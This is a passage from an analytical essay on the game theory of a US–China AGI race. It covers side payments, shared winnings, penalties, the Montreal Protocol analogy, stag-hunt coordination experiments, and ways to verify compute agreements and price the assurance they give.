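All three changes reduce the gain from racing from 16 to 8, so under any of them a state will hold back if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will too. The payments cost somebody 16 when they work, whereas the penalties cost nothing. Two states might even agree to the penalties, since each would get 60 instead of the 50 it gets when both race. But somebody has to be able to impose the penalties, and a penalty that fails to deter leaves the states worse off than before.

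Sharing works by shrinking the prize. If the winner gives k to the loser, first place is worth A − k and second place B + k, so the gap falls by 2k. In the example, the racing gain becomes

0.2 × (80 − 2k) = 16 − 0.4k.

When k is 15, this equals c, and a state that trusts its rival not to race is indifferent between racing and holding back. Any larger transfer turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. When k is 40, the two places are worth the same, and a state has no reason to race even if its rival does.

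Two equal states lose nothing on average by agreeing to share, because each is as likely to receive the transfer as to pay it. A leader would lose on average, because it is more likely to pay. If it had an 88% chance of winning after a mutual slowdown, a transfer of 20 would cost it about 15 on average, so it might want something else in return.

The bigger difficulty is that the transfer is due only after somebody has won, when the winner may be too powerful for anyone to make it pay. If the states think there is a 50% chance that a winner would keep the promise, k must exceed 30 instead of 15. If they put the chance below 37.5%, even a promise to share equally is not enough.

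Tan derives a stricter condition. If z is the loser's share of a safe AGI, the suicide region disappears when z is at least

(1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

With the values used earlier (a deployment cost I of 10, a 50% chance π of success and damage D of 100), z has to be about 45%, or about 48% if D is 200. At 50%, deploying first brings no advantage. Tan suggests a treaty based on the "windfall clause" that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, under which the winner would share its profits from AGI. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because the world can recover from a delay but not from a catastrophe.

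The share is so large because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the state does not. Suppose that AGI is worth 130. Then g is 55 and c is 50, so the game is only just a prisoner's dilemma. A state that deploys expects 65(1 − z) − 60. If it waits, it gets zero if its rival also waits and 65z − 50 if its rival deploys. A share of about 8% is therefore enough to make a state wait if it is sure its rival will wait, but it needs about 42% if it is sure its rival will deploy.

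Tan recommends combining sharing with liability, because a state that expects to lose its independence by coming second may decide that winning is worth forfeiting its collateral. Sharing reduces the fear of coming second. Tan also recommends pairing it with verification to prevent a last-minute sprint.

### Rewards and penalties in simulations

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with penalties in the team's earlier model, where a disaster harms only the developer that ignored safety. A careful developer can give up some of its own speed to slow down a careless rival or speed up a careful one.

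In the range of risks where careless behaviour spreads against the common interest (33% to 78% in the earlier example), penalties usually reduced careless development at least as much as rewards did. Penalties worked even when they were inefficient, because a developer that gives up as much speed as it takes from its rival can bring both to a halt, which stops the rival from winning by being careless. If the prize is large, this gives careful developers the advantage at any risk above 33%. Rewards help only if they add more speed to the recipient than the giver loses. If a developer gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to another's, developers who give rewards have the advantage over careless ones at any risk above 44%.

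When the risk is below 33%, careless speed benefits everyone in the model, and efficient penalties suppress it while rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore think rewards are safer when nobody knows the risk, and penalties are stronger when the risk is clearly high. A government unsure how large c is could take this as a reason to start with payments, but the model assumes developers copy whatever earns more, and its rewards are extra speed, which would defeat an agreement to slow down.

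The simulations also suggest that few may be willing to pay. Developers who gave rewards stayed rare because a careful developer did better by collecting rewards without giving any. Governments that would benefit from a slowdown have the same reason to let others pay for it.

### Threatening to race again

States might avoid payments if each could threaten to resume racing. Abraham and colleagues model this with a game in which two countries choose their pace of development in every round until AGI arrives. Both follow a rule called a grim trigger: they begin carefully, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on.

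Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in any one round, and suppose first that ordinary AI products earn the same at either pace. A state that breaks the agreement has a head start for one round, so it gains h × g. It also starts a race that will end in the shared loss, c. The threat of a race therefore works if c is greater than h × g. In the example, this is true when h is below 62.5%. Above that, a trusting state needs a payment of h × g − c as well.

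| Chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds | Value of the head start | Price of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 8 | 0 |
| 80% | 12.8 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 16 | 6 |

The last row is the single-choice game. The threat can make such a difference because a round lasts only until the rival notices and reacts. If inspectors would report a breach within weeks, h could stay low until AGI was close.

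Earnings along the way can strengthen or weaken the threat. Let m be what each state earns per round when both hold back, n what it earns when both race, and f what it earns by racing alone. The condition becomes

c + (m − n)(1 − h)/h > h × g + (1 − h)(f − n).

If h is 10%, the states can expect nine more rounds before AGI. If racing earned 1 more per round, whether one state raced or both, the left side would be 1 and the right side 1.6, so the threat would fail. A payment of about 0.07 a round, which a state would lose for good by racing, would make the threat work. Without the threat, deterring racing would take a payment of 6.

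In most repeated games, the threat of punishment in the next round deters cheating. However, AGI arrives only once, so a state that cheats may win before the other can punish it. Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of AGI and leave a changing chance to future work. Suppose both states can foresee the round in which the chance will rise to 80% and stay there. They will race from that round on unless someone pays them. In the round before, neither has any future cooperation to lose by racing, so both race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The threat of punishment is more reliable if nobody knows when AGI will come, or if detection stays fast enough to keep h low to the end.

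Models with private accident risk also suggest that retaliation may do little to encourage caution. Han and colleagues found that in a short race for a large prize, adding developers who start carefully and then copy their rival did not make careful behaviour more common. In a simplified model of the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, conditional caution was the only equilibrium when the maximum private risk was 90%, but not at the lower levels tested. A penalty for racing could have the same effect as a high private risk.

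### What the Montreal Protocol paid for

The best-known treaty that combined payments with penalties is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The economist Scott Barrett analysed its design in *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), a pamphlet for the British think tank Policy Exchange.

Under a 1990 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, rich countries pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of meeting their obligations, through the Multilateral Fund. The United Nations scale of assessments sets each rich country's contribution, which makes it harder to leave the bill to others. By 2009 rich countries had contributed more than $2.5 billion. Developing countries had easier limits at first but eventually had to meet the same ones as everyone else.

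The protocol also bans members from trading these chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-members. Without the ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold to those inside it. Members wanted to prevent this, so their threat to stop trading was credible. Barrett notes that they never had to carry it out.

Some invented figures show how the trade ban and the payments work together. Suppose a country would spend 5 on replacing its CFCs and gain 1 from the effect of its own cuts on the ozone layer. Without the ban, it would be better off by 4 if it stayed out, whatever other countries did. Now suppose the ban costs an outsider 6 if every other country has joined, and proportionately less if fewer have.

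| Payment to the country | Share of other countries that must join before it wants to |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 0% |

The ban alone turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country may wait for the others. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019) that linking trade to a global public good creates a coordination game at best. Adding the payment lowers the number of countries that have to go first.

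In the Policy Exchange pamphlet, Barrett himself puts more weight on fairness. The payments ensure that developing countries are no worse off for joining, and the ban makes them worse off if they stay out. He thinks countries accept this threat as legitimate because it enforces a deal that compensates them and that they helped write.

India's decision fits this account. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India at first resisted joining because it planned to make and use more CFCs. India signed in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and other countries promised to help pay for the phase-out. It had both incentives at once, so the case doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough.

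*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) sets three conditions for a successful climate treaty: countries must join it, they must comply with it, and it must require them to change their behaviour substantially. A treaty can easily meet one or two of these conditions by giving up the third. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Canada and Japan ratified it only in return for rules that weakened their targets. Canada's emissions in 2005 were still 30% above its target, and its government had given up on meeting that target. An AI agreement could likewise attract every major power by requiring almost no slowdown.

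Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. The Policy Exchange pamphlet points out that such a country could threaten to stay out of the next period unless it got a generous new target. An AI agreement that punished racing only by tightening the limits on a state's next model would have the same flaw, since the state could leave.

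By contrast, a threat can work when carrying it out suits the side that makes it. Barrett's example is the American steel tariffs of 2002. After the World Trade Organization ruled against them, the European Union prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

### Where the likeness to AI fails

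Barrett regards ozone as an unusually favourable case. Losing the ozone layer would have harmed every country, replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that most countries expected the benefits of acting to exceed the costs, and that some influential states had reason to act even alone. Those states were in a situation closer to a harmony game than a prisoner's dilemma, and they could afford to pay the others. With AI, the states best able to pay also gain the most from racing.

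Frontier AI also has no obvious replacement. More limited systems might provide many of the civilian benefits, just as new refrigerants still cool food. But part of the gain from racing comes from being ahead of a rival, which no substitute can give to both sides.

A trade ban would also take less from a state that raced for AGI than from a country outside the Montreal Protocol. That country lost customers for its CFCs, whereas a state could use much of AGI's value at home, in its armed forces and economy. Cutting off advanced chips would do more, because it would slow the race. But Washington already restricts chip sales to China, so part of its remaining leverage is an offer to relax the restrictions, and relaxing them would help China to race. A ban on everything made with the help of AI would be even harder to carry out. The negotiators at Montreal considered a similar ban on goods made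 using CFCs, and experts advised them that it was impracticable.

A single breach can also do more harm with AI than with CFCs. A country that secretly makes CFCs for a year does limited damage, and other countries have time to respond, but a state that secretly races for a year might reach AGI. It is also harder to agree on how much to compensate a state for not racing. Experts can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but they can't audit how much a government values its military position.

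### A payer who cannot commit

A state that gives up racing for yearly payments has to trust the payer's future governments. In the example, 0.3 a year was enough if the payments were certain to continue. Suppose instead that the payments have a 10% chance each year of stopping for good. If the state could then start racing and still gain 6, it would need about 0.33 a year, only slightly more than before. If it had dismantled its programme and could no longer race, it would need 1 a year. An unreliable payer therefore has to pay about three times as much for a restraint the state can't undo as for a pause.

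*Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* studies agreements in which each country promises to cut its emissions further for every cut another makes. If countries are free to break these promises, the promises are only "cheap talk" and the countries are back in the original game. The same is true of a government's promise to match its rival's restraint in AI, if that government would rather race once the rival has stopped.

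The payer can reduce this problem by handing over the money before it is due. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* describes a scheme whose refunds are meant to give countries a reason to join, comply and stay. Two rival states could each deposit 17 with a third party, and a state that raced alone would forfeit its deposit to the other. It would end up with 49, less than the 60 it would get by holding back. A state that held back alone would end up with 51, slightly more than the 50 it would get by racing too. Restraint would therefore be better whatever the rival did, and if both held back, each would get its deposit back. The states would still have to find a third party that both trusted and neither could coerce.

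### Payments that help a state to race

Paying a state in chips or computing power can increase the compensation it needs to hold back. Suppose that new chips would give a state that raced alone an 80% chance of being first instead of 70%, but would make no difference if both states held back. Its payoff from racing alone would rise from 66 to 74, so it would need 14 to hold back instead of 6. If the chips were worth only 7 to it in other uses, less than the 8 they added to its payoff from racing alone, the payment would have made racing more attractive. The chips would be difficult to take back, and the state would keep any improvements it had already made with them.

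Money can have the same effect more slowly, because a government that receives it for hospitals can move its own hospital funds to AI. Access to a model that runs on the payer's computers is safer, since the payer can switch it off, though the recipient would depend on the payer. Payments for a specific conversion, like those of the Multilateral Fund, are harder to divert than cash. An AI equivalent might pay to convert a training centre to medical or weather research, provided inspectors could check what the centre was running.

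### A prize too large to match

Even a very large prize need not make a rival's restraint too expensive to buy. A state that is holding back gains g + c, or 26, when its rival does the same, which is more than the g − c, or 6, that a trusting rival wants in return. If the gap between first and second place were 800 instead of 80, the rival would want 150, but its restraint would be worth 170 to the state.

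The state may not be able to afford the payment. At $10 billion a point, 150 points would be $1.5 trillion. The rival may also value winning far more than the state values preventing it, and money may do little to compensate a government that expects to lose its independence by coming second.

Outsiders would pay less because they gain only from the reduced danger. An outsider that stood to lose 10 from a catastrophe would not pay 12 to restrain both states. Two such outsiders could pay 6 each and both come out ahead, but each would rather the other paid.

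A side payment set as a share of the winnings grows with the prize, so nobody has to raise $1.5 trillion in advance. With the gap at 800, the winner would have to promise the loser more than 375, which is close to an equal split, and the loser would have to believe that the winner would pay.

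## Providing assurance when states prefer mutual restraint

When the shared loss c is larger than the racing gain g, a state will hold back without payment if it is sure its rival will too. Two states with these payoffs can still end up racing, because each has to act before it can be sure the other will hold back.

### How much confidence is enough

By the earlier price formula, a state in a stag hunt needs no payment once its confidence is above

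q* = g/c.

With g at 16 and c at 40, q* is 0.4. At exactly that confidence, restraint and racing are both worth 26.4.

Each state will hold back only if it is at least 40% confident that the other will, and the other's choice depends on its own confidence in the first. Both governments can prefer mutual restraint, know that the other prefers it too, and still race because each expects the other to abandon restraint out of fear.

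In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test of which equilibrium is safer. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim explain it for the stag hunt in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2020). A choice is risk dominant if it is the better reply to a player who is equally likely to make either choice. Restraint is risk dominant only if q* is below one half, so c must be more than twice g.

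| Shared loss c, with g = 16 | Confidence needed | Gain from restraint at 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | −6 |
| 32 | 50% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 4 |
| 80 | 20% | 24 |

If c is between 16 and 32, the states are in a stag hunt, but racing is the safer, or risk-dominant, choice. Harsanyi and Selten expected players to choose the equilibrium they all prefer, and gave risk dominance a secondary role. Experiments suggest players choose that equilibrium less often than Harsanyi and Selten expected.

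### Coordination failure in the laboratory

The best-known experiment is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design and compares it to Rousseau's stag hunt. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. In each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

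Everybody did best if all chose 7, and nobody could gain by switching alone. Yet within ten rounds 72% of the students had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, so that a student lost nothing by choosing 7 when others did not. Now 84% chose 7 immediately, and 96% by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought back the cost of effort, choosing 7 became risky again, and 84% fell to the lowest effort within five rounds despite having just been through several rounds of full cooperation.

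The size of the group explains much of this. Choosing 7 earns more on average than choosing 1 only if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else chooses 7. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 must be about 95% likely to do so. Van Huyck and colleagues also put students in pairs, and most pairs that stayed together reached the highest effort. As Crawford puts it, most people seem to think the highest effort is a good bet in small groups but not in large ones.

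Pairs of strangers do less well. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) had 192 people play one of three two-player stag hunts for 75 rounds. All three games required 80% confidence, but they differed in how much a player lost by choosing the worse reply. The paper found that the size of this loss helped to explain people's choices. A follow-up, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, found that the size of the loss had no effect when the relative riskiness of the two choices stayed the same, but that changing the relative riskiness had a sharp effect.

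Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects, then ran their own. In one part, 70 students played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Two players who both chose stag earned 90 points each, and two who both chose hare earned 60 each. The payoffs when players chose differently varied between games. Five of the 16 games are shown below.

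| Confidence needed | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 53% | 43% | 19% |
| 67% | 44% | 10% |

A large majority cooperated in the game that needs 40% confidence, the same threshold as in the running example. But players stopped choosing stag in a game with a threshold of 47%, where stag was still risk dominant. In a game with a threshold of 43%, one session ended with more than 90% choosing stag and another with less than 20%. The threshold also does not fully predict cooperation. Half the students still chose stag in the last round of a game that required 80% confidence, perhaps because a player whose partner chose hare earned only 20 points less from stag than from hare. Students also cooperated more when they played a single game instead of 16 at once.

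Promises of restraint help, even though a state that plans to race would make them too. With c at 40, such a state gets 36 if its rival holds back and 20 if its rival races, so it wants its rival to hold back. When Russell Cooper and colleagues let both players announce their intentions in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), most pairs reached the outcome they both preferred. Without announcements, nearly everybody chose the safe option. A promise may work by showing that the player making it understands the game.

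### From students to governments

The general result probably carries over here: a preference for mutual restraint is not enough to ensure cooperation, but states are more likely to cooperate when they need less confidence in each other to do so. Raising c relative to g, or reducing the loss to a state that restrains itself when the other does not, should therefore help even while states remain uncertain of each other's restraint.

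The percentages do not carry over to governments. The students knew each other's payoffs, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing knows how the other values the danger. A student who lost 60 cents could try again a minute later, but a government may not get another chance. So if the decision is made only once, such as whether to start building superintelligence, the first-round figures are a better analogy than the last-round ones. If governments can watch each other's programmes for years, the later rounds are more relevant, including the sessions that collapsed.

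Two leading states look like the pairs in the experiments, which is encouraging. But if five states were developing frontier AI and any one could cause the catastrophe alone, each would need all four others to hold back. Assuming the states decide independently, each would have to think every other state about 80% likely to hold back to be 40% confident that all four would.

### What inspectors could check

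Verification is the most direct way to raise q. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is holding back, and inspectors would detect secret racing 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the state should raise its confidence to 68%. That is enough if c is 40, but not if c is 20. A second, independent inspection of the same quality that also found nothing would raise its confidence to 91%.

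Most verification proposals aim to detect large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) explains that people understand the dangers of AI too poorly to write a ban on dangerous development directly. It proposes excluding computers that could not support a large run, then checking that the remaining chips are not being used for one. This approach suits an agreement to pause or give up frontier training. It is much less suited to an agreement to develop AI more carefully, because counting chips and monitoring what they run cannot show whether a laboratory has done its safety work.

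*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and adopts a scheme that first moves AI chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors could then watch what the chips run, audit training runs afterwards, limit what the hardware can do and require approval in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds ways to find undeclared chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews controls built into the chips. The table lists some of these measures and the main drawback of each.

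| Measure | How it could raise confidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and suppliers' records | They could reveal large hidden data centres. | They can miss training spread over many small sites. |
| Inspections and cameras | They could show that nobody has moved or altered the chips. | Inspectors may see sensitive equipment. |
| Monitoring of power or data traffic | It could show whether chips run only declared jobs. | It says nothing about undeclared chips. |
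| Licences built into chips | Chips would slow down or stop if a regulator did not renew the licence. | Whoever controls the licences can disable them. |
| Whistleblowers | They could expose a secret project of any size. | A state must protect people who reveal its secrets. |

Some of these tools are far from ready. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a test from November that compared the current feeding a GPU, the chip used to train most AI models, with earlier recordings of declared jobs. The check worked when the recordings covered every declared job. If a declared job was missing from them, the alarm sounded almost continuously while it ran. If researchers had used a job to set the alarm's threshold but not to teach the monitor what was normal, the monitor could miss real violations. An alarm also meant only that a job was undeclared, not that it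 was training. The recordings came from the researchers' own honest runs, but a state that planned to cheat could tamper with its recordings. The test also monitored only one GPU, while frontier training uses many at once.

Rivals may not trust each other's equipment either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of all data entering and leaving a chip cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. It leaves undeclared chips to other methods, and that gap greatly affects q. Suppose half of all cheaters would train on hidden chips, which a check of declared chips would miss. A clean result from the inspectors in the earlier example would then raise the state's confidence from 30% to only 42%, barely enough with c at 40.

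Restrictions on research are harder still to verify. A state could obey a limit on training while finding methods that need far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checking the code of monitored training runs for new methods. Software could review the code, so inspectors could learn whether it complied without reading all of it. But a developer could disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one, just as people already trick AI systems into ignoring their safeguards.

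Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the need for secrecy is the usual obstacle to arms control, because inspections must prove compliance without revealing enough to endanger the inspected state. This is hardest when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, as may be the case with general-purpose AI. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence, because they expect developing it to require unusually large data centres, which a state could keep separate from the computers that run its military AI. They accept that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

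### How soon a breach must come to light

Inspectors also have to find a breach quickly. Fudenberg and Koh show how much a delay in detection matters in their September 2026 model of two firms that can race, stop or keep to a safe pace. A racing firm advances at speed 1, and safety research advances at a slower speed, s. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The effective hazard, λ, is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race exactly as harmful as it is in the model.

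Keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium if

λ ≥ (1 − s)(α − β),

and racing is an equilibrium if

λ ≤ (1 − s)α.

The first condition compares both firms racing with both keeping to the safe pace. Racing makes each firm faster by 1 − s, but the rival's progress cancels part of the benefit. In the second condition, the rival races anyway, so a firm that slows down loses the full benefit of its extra speed. With s at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between these thresholds, the firms could settle on either outcome, though both would prefer the safe pace, and assurance can help them reach it. This range widens as β rises, because each firm is then harmed more by the other's progress.

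Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour the safe pace. But if the danger grows steadily as capabilities pull ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as capabilities do in a race.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A firm that cheats builds up a lead of 1 − s for each unit of delay. If the hazard is below the lower threshold, the safe pace cannot be sustained, however short the delay. If it is above the upper threshold, the safe pace can survive any delay. If it is between the two, the safe pace can survive delays up to a maximum length, provided that the hazard never rises above the upper threshold during a race. With the figures above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, that maximum is about 0.09 units of time when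 the hazard is 0.6 and about 0.35 when it is 0.8, so inspectors have more time when the race is more dangerous.

Outside evaluators working inside the firms, such as METR's, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment. Between two governments, each would have to admit the other's evaluators, or both would have to agree on neutral ones. Even then, in the model with delays, it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race, so early warning makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

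### Signals, small steps and incident reports

Inspectors can report a rival's actions but not its preferences. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) treats trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state can earn trust with a costly signal, a concession large enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would not make it. Kydd interprets Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s, including a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops, as costly signals.

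In the running example, suppose both states will race unless one sends a signal that persuades the other to hold back. Having persuaded the other, a state in a prisoner's dilemma (c = 10) would race alone and get 66 instead of 50, a gain of 16. A state in a stag hunt (c = 40) would also hold back and get 60 instead of 20, a gain of 40. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by between 16 and 40 is therefore worthwhile only for the state in the stag hunt. In general, the reduction has to be between g and c.

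A government might send such a signal by halting a large training run or opening its leading laboratory to foreign inspectors. But its rival might race anyway, leaving the government further behind. Where possible, the government should therefore give up money or prestige more than its ability to catch up.

States can limit this danger by moving in small steps and continuing only if the other side reciprocates. Suppose a state is 30% confident in its rival and c is 40. Holding back completely would lose it 4 on average, so it would refuse. A first step one-tenth as large would lose it only 0.4 on average. If the rival took the same step, and this raised the state's confidence to 90%, the remaining nine-tenths of the deal would be worth about 31 more to it than a race. A 30% chance of gaining 31 is worth about 9, which is much more than the 0.4 the state expects to lose on the first step.

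This depends on the 90% figure. A rival that means to cheat may match a few early steps that give up little and then race at the end, so later steps have to demand enough sacrifice to test its intentions. Small steps also reveal less at once about each side's facilities, but they take longer, and there may not be much time if one side is close to AGI.

Incident reports, such as those the US–China channel is meant to carry, raise confidence less directly, by letting a government compare them with what it already knows. Suppose an honest rival would report an intrusion 90% of the time and a secretive one 30% of the time. Two reports of intrusions that the government had already detected would raise its belief in the rival's honesty from 50% to 90%. It would then have more reason to believe the rival's declarations about chips and training. Both sides may also conclude from the reports that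 the danger is greater than they thought, which lowers the confidence each needs. However, each side also reveals weaknesses that its rival could exploit before anyone fixes them.

### Insuring the state that holds back alone

A guarantor could also promise to pay 16 to a state that holds back if inspectors find its rival racing. Like the promise to the shop owners, this would remove the main risk of restraint. With c at 40, it raises the payoff from holding back alone from 4 to 20, the same as the payoff from mutual racing. The guarantor pays nothing if both states hold back, and never pays more than one state, because only one can hold back while the other races.

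A smaller indemnity, i, still helps. It lowers the confidence a state needs to

(g − i)/(c − i),

so a promise of 8 would reduce it from 40% to 25%. The free-effort rounds run by van Huyck and colleagues support the idea, since they too protected people who cooperated when others did not. The collapse that followed suggests that an indemnity has to last as long as the agreement.

The hard part is keeping the promise to pay. Suppose the loss of 40 is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would cost 200. If the guarantor pays only once the race is over, it cannot pay after a catastrophe, so it has to promise 20 to make up for the cases in which it cannot pay. If a rival that won the race could also block the payment, the money would arrive only if the careful state won and no catastrophe happened, which is when that state would need it least. With a 30% chance of winning, that happens 24% of the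 time, so the promise would have to be about 67.

An indemnity is therefore credible only if it is due when inspectors find the breach, before anyone has won. Deposits like those described earlier would make this easier, because a third party would already hold the cheater's money. Quick detection would also reduce the indemnity, to 1.6 if there were only a 10% chance that AGI would arrive before the victim could start racing too.

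Money may not be the best compensation for a state that fears for its independence. A guarantor could instead hold AI chips in reserve and release them to the victim. If the chips raised the victim's chance of winning from 30% back to 50%, they would be worth exactly 16 to it. But the chips would lose value in storage, and finding someone to hold them would be as hard as finding someone to hold deposits.

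The guarantor also needs good evidence. If inspectors would miss half of all breaches, the guarantor has to promise 32 to offer the same protection. A state that is safely holding back might then be tempted to accuse its rival falsely to collect the money. A neutral body that both sides had accepted in advance would have to decide whether to pay.

### What assurance costs

A state in a stag hunt may still want compensation for the inspections themselves. Let v be what it loses by accepting them, including exposed secrets and civilian uses of AI that it has to give up. If it avoids this cost by racing, the price of restraint becomes

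t = max(0, g + v − q·c).

The figures below are invented. They show what a state would want under four arrangements, with g at 16.

| Arrangement | Cost v | Confidence q | Price if c = 40 | Price if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 30% | 4 | 10 |
| Light monitoring | 2 | 60% | 0 | 6 |
| Intrusive inspection | 10 | 90% | 0 | 8 |
| Chips switched off | 26 | 99% | 2.4 | 22.2 |

An inspection reduces the compensation a state requires only if the confidence it adds, multiplied by c, exceeds v. When c is 20, the state requires more compensation under intrusive inspection than under light monitoring, even though intrusive inspection gives it far more confidence. If g + v is greater than c, the state will require compensation even if it is certain that its rival will show restraint.

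The case in the last row is a real possibility. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if states do not trust chip monitoring, they may have to give full access to everything the chips run. As a last resort, they could power the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. They would then lose the income from running existing models and the chance to train new ones.

Part of v is easier to compensate than the temptation to race, because a payer can estimate the revenue that an idle data centre loses, or fund the inspectors and their equipment. It can also reduce the loss by paying for tools that both sides trust enough to let approved models keep running. Lost military secrets are much harder to price, and a government might reasonably refuse to sell them.

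A country whose hospitals, factories and offices depend on AI can lose much more by switching off its chips than one that uses little AI, so the same inspections may require different compensation for each state. As countries come to rely on AI more, v is also likely to grow, so an agreement that needs no payment now could need one later.

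## Making an offer when the game is uncertain

An adviser preparing an offer rarely knows how large the other state thinks the shared loss, c, is. The public record of Washington and Beijing fits more than one game. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders can interpret the same uncertainty differently, even within one government. A defence ministry might put c at 10 and a science ministry at 40, and the adviser may not know which of them will decide.

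### Two ways to misjudge the game

Suppose the payer wants the state to slow down, the racing gain (g) is 16, and the state is only 25% confident (q) that its rival will slow down too. By the price formula, g − q·c, the state would want 13.5 if it puts c at 10 and 6 if it puts c at 40. If good inspections raised its confidence to 90%, it would want 7 in the first case and nothing in the second.

| Offer | Confidence | If c = 10 | If c = 40 |
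|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | 90% | Races, because it wants 7 | Holds back |
| Payment of 6 | 25% | Races, because it wants 13.5 | Only just holds back |
| Payment of 13.5 | 25% | Only just holds back | Holds back, but would have taken 6 |
| Inspections and a payment of 7 | 90% | Only just holds back | Holds back, but would have taken nothing |

An adviser who assumes a stag hunt and offers only inspections gets nothing if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, while one who wrongly assumes a prisoner's dilemma and offers only money pays the state more than twice what it wants. A payment fitted to the stag hunt may also stop being enough if the state loses confidence in its rival, because its price in that game depends heavily on confidence. If a hostile speech by the rival cut the state's confidence from 25% to 10%, its price would rise from 6 to 12 in the stag hunt (c = 40), but only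 from 13.5 to 15 in the prisoner's dilemma (c = 10).

The combined offer works in both games, and its payment can be 6.5 lower than with money alone. It still pays a stag hunter 7 that it didn't need. A careful payer would offer 8 instead of 7, so that the deal survived a drop in confidence to 80%.

Whether inspections are worth buying depends on what they cost and how much confidence they add.

| Confidence after inspections | Payment that works in both games | Most the inspections can cost |
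|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 7 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 6 | 7.5 |

The amount in the last column has to cover the state's inspection costs as well as the payer's. If intrusive inspections cost the state 10 in exposed secrets and lost business, it would want a payment of 17 when c is 10, and the payer would do better to offer 13.5 without inspections. Weak inspections that leave confidence at 50% save the payer only 2.5 if it must allow for both games. If the payer knew that c was 40, weak inspections would be enough without a payment.

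A payer could also offer inspections without money, betting that the game is a stag hunt. Suppose the state's restraint is worth 26 to the payer. Including the payment of 7 guarantees the payer 19, before the cost of inspections, so it should leave the money out only if it is more than 73% sure that c is 40. A payer with more at stake has more reason to include the payment. If restraint were worth 100, it would need to be more than 93% sure to leave the money out.

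The contract described earlier, which pays 6 if the rival holds back and 16 if the rival races, also covers both games. But someone still has to find out whether the rival is racing, and the state has to believe that it will be paid the 16 if so.

None of these offers would work in a deadlock, which may be how Trump sees the race. In the earlier example where a world without AGI is worth only 30 to each state and c is 10, a state that was 90% sure its rival would give up AGI would want 58 to do the same.

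### How small doubts can decide the outcome

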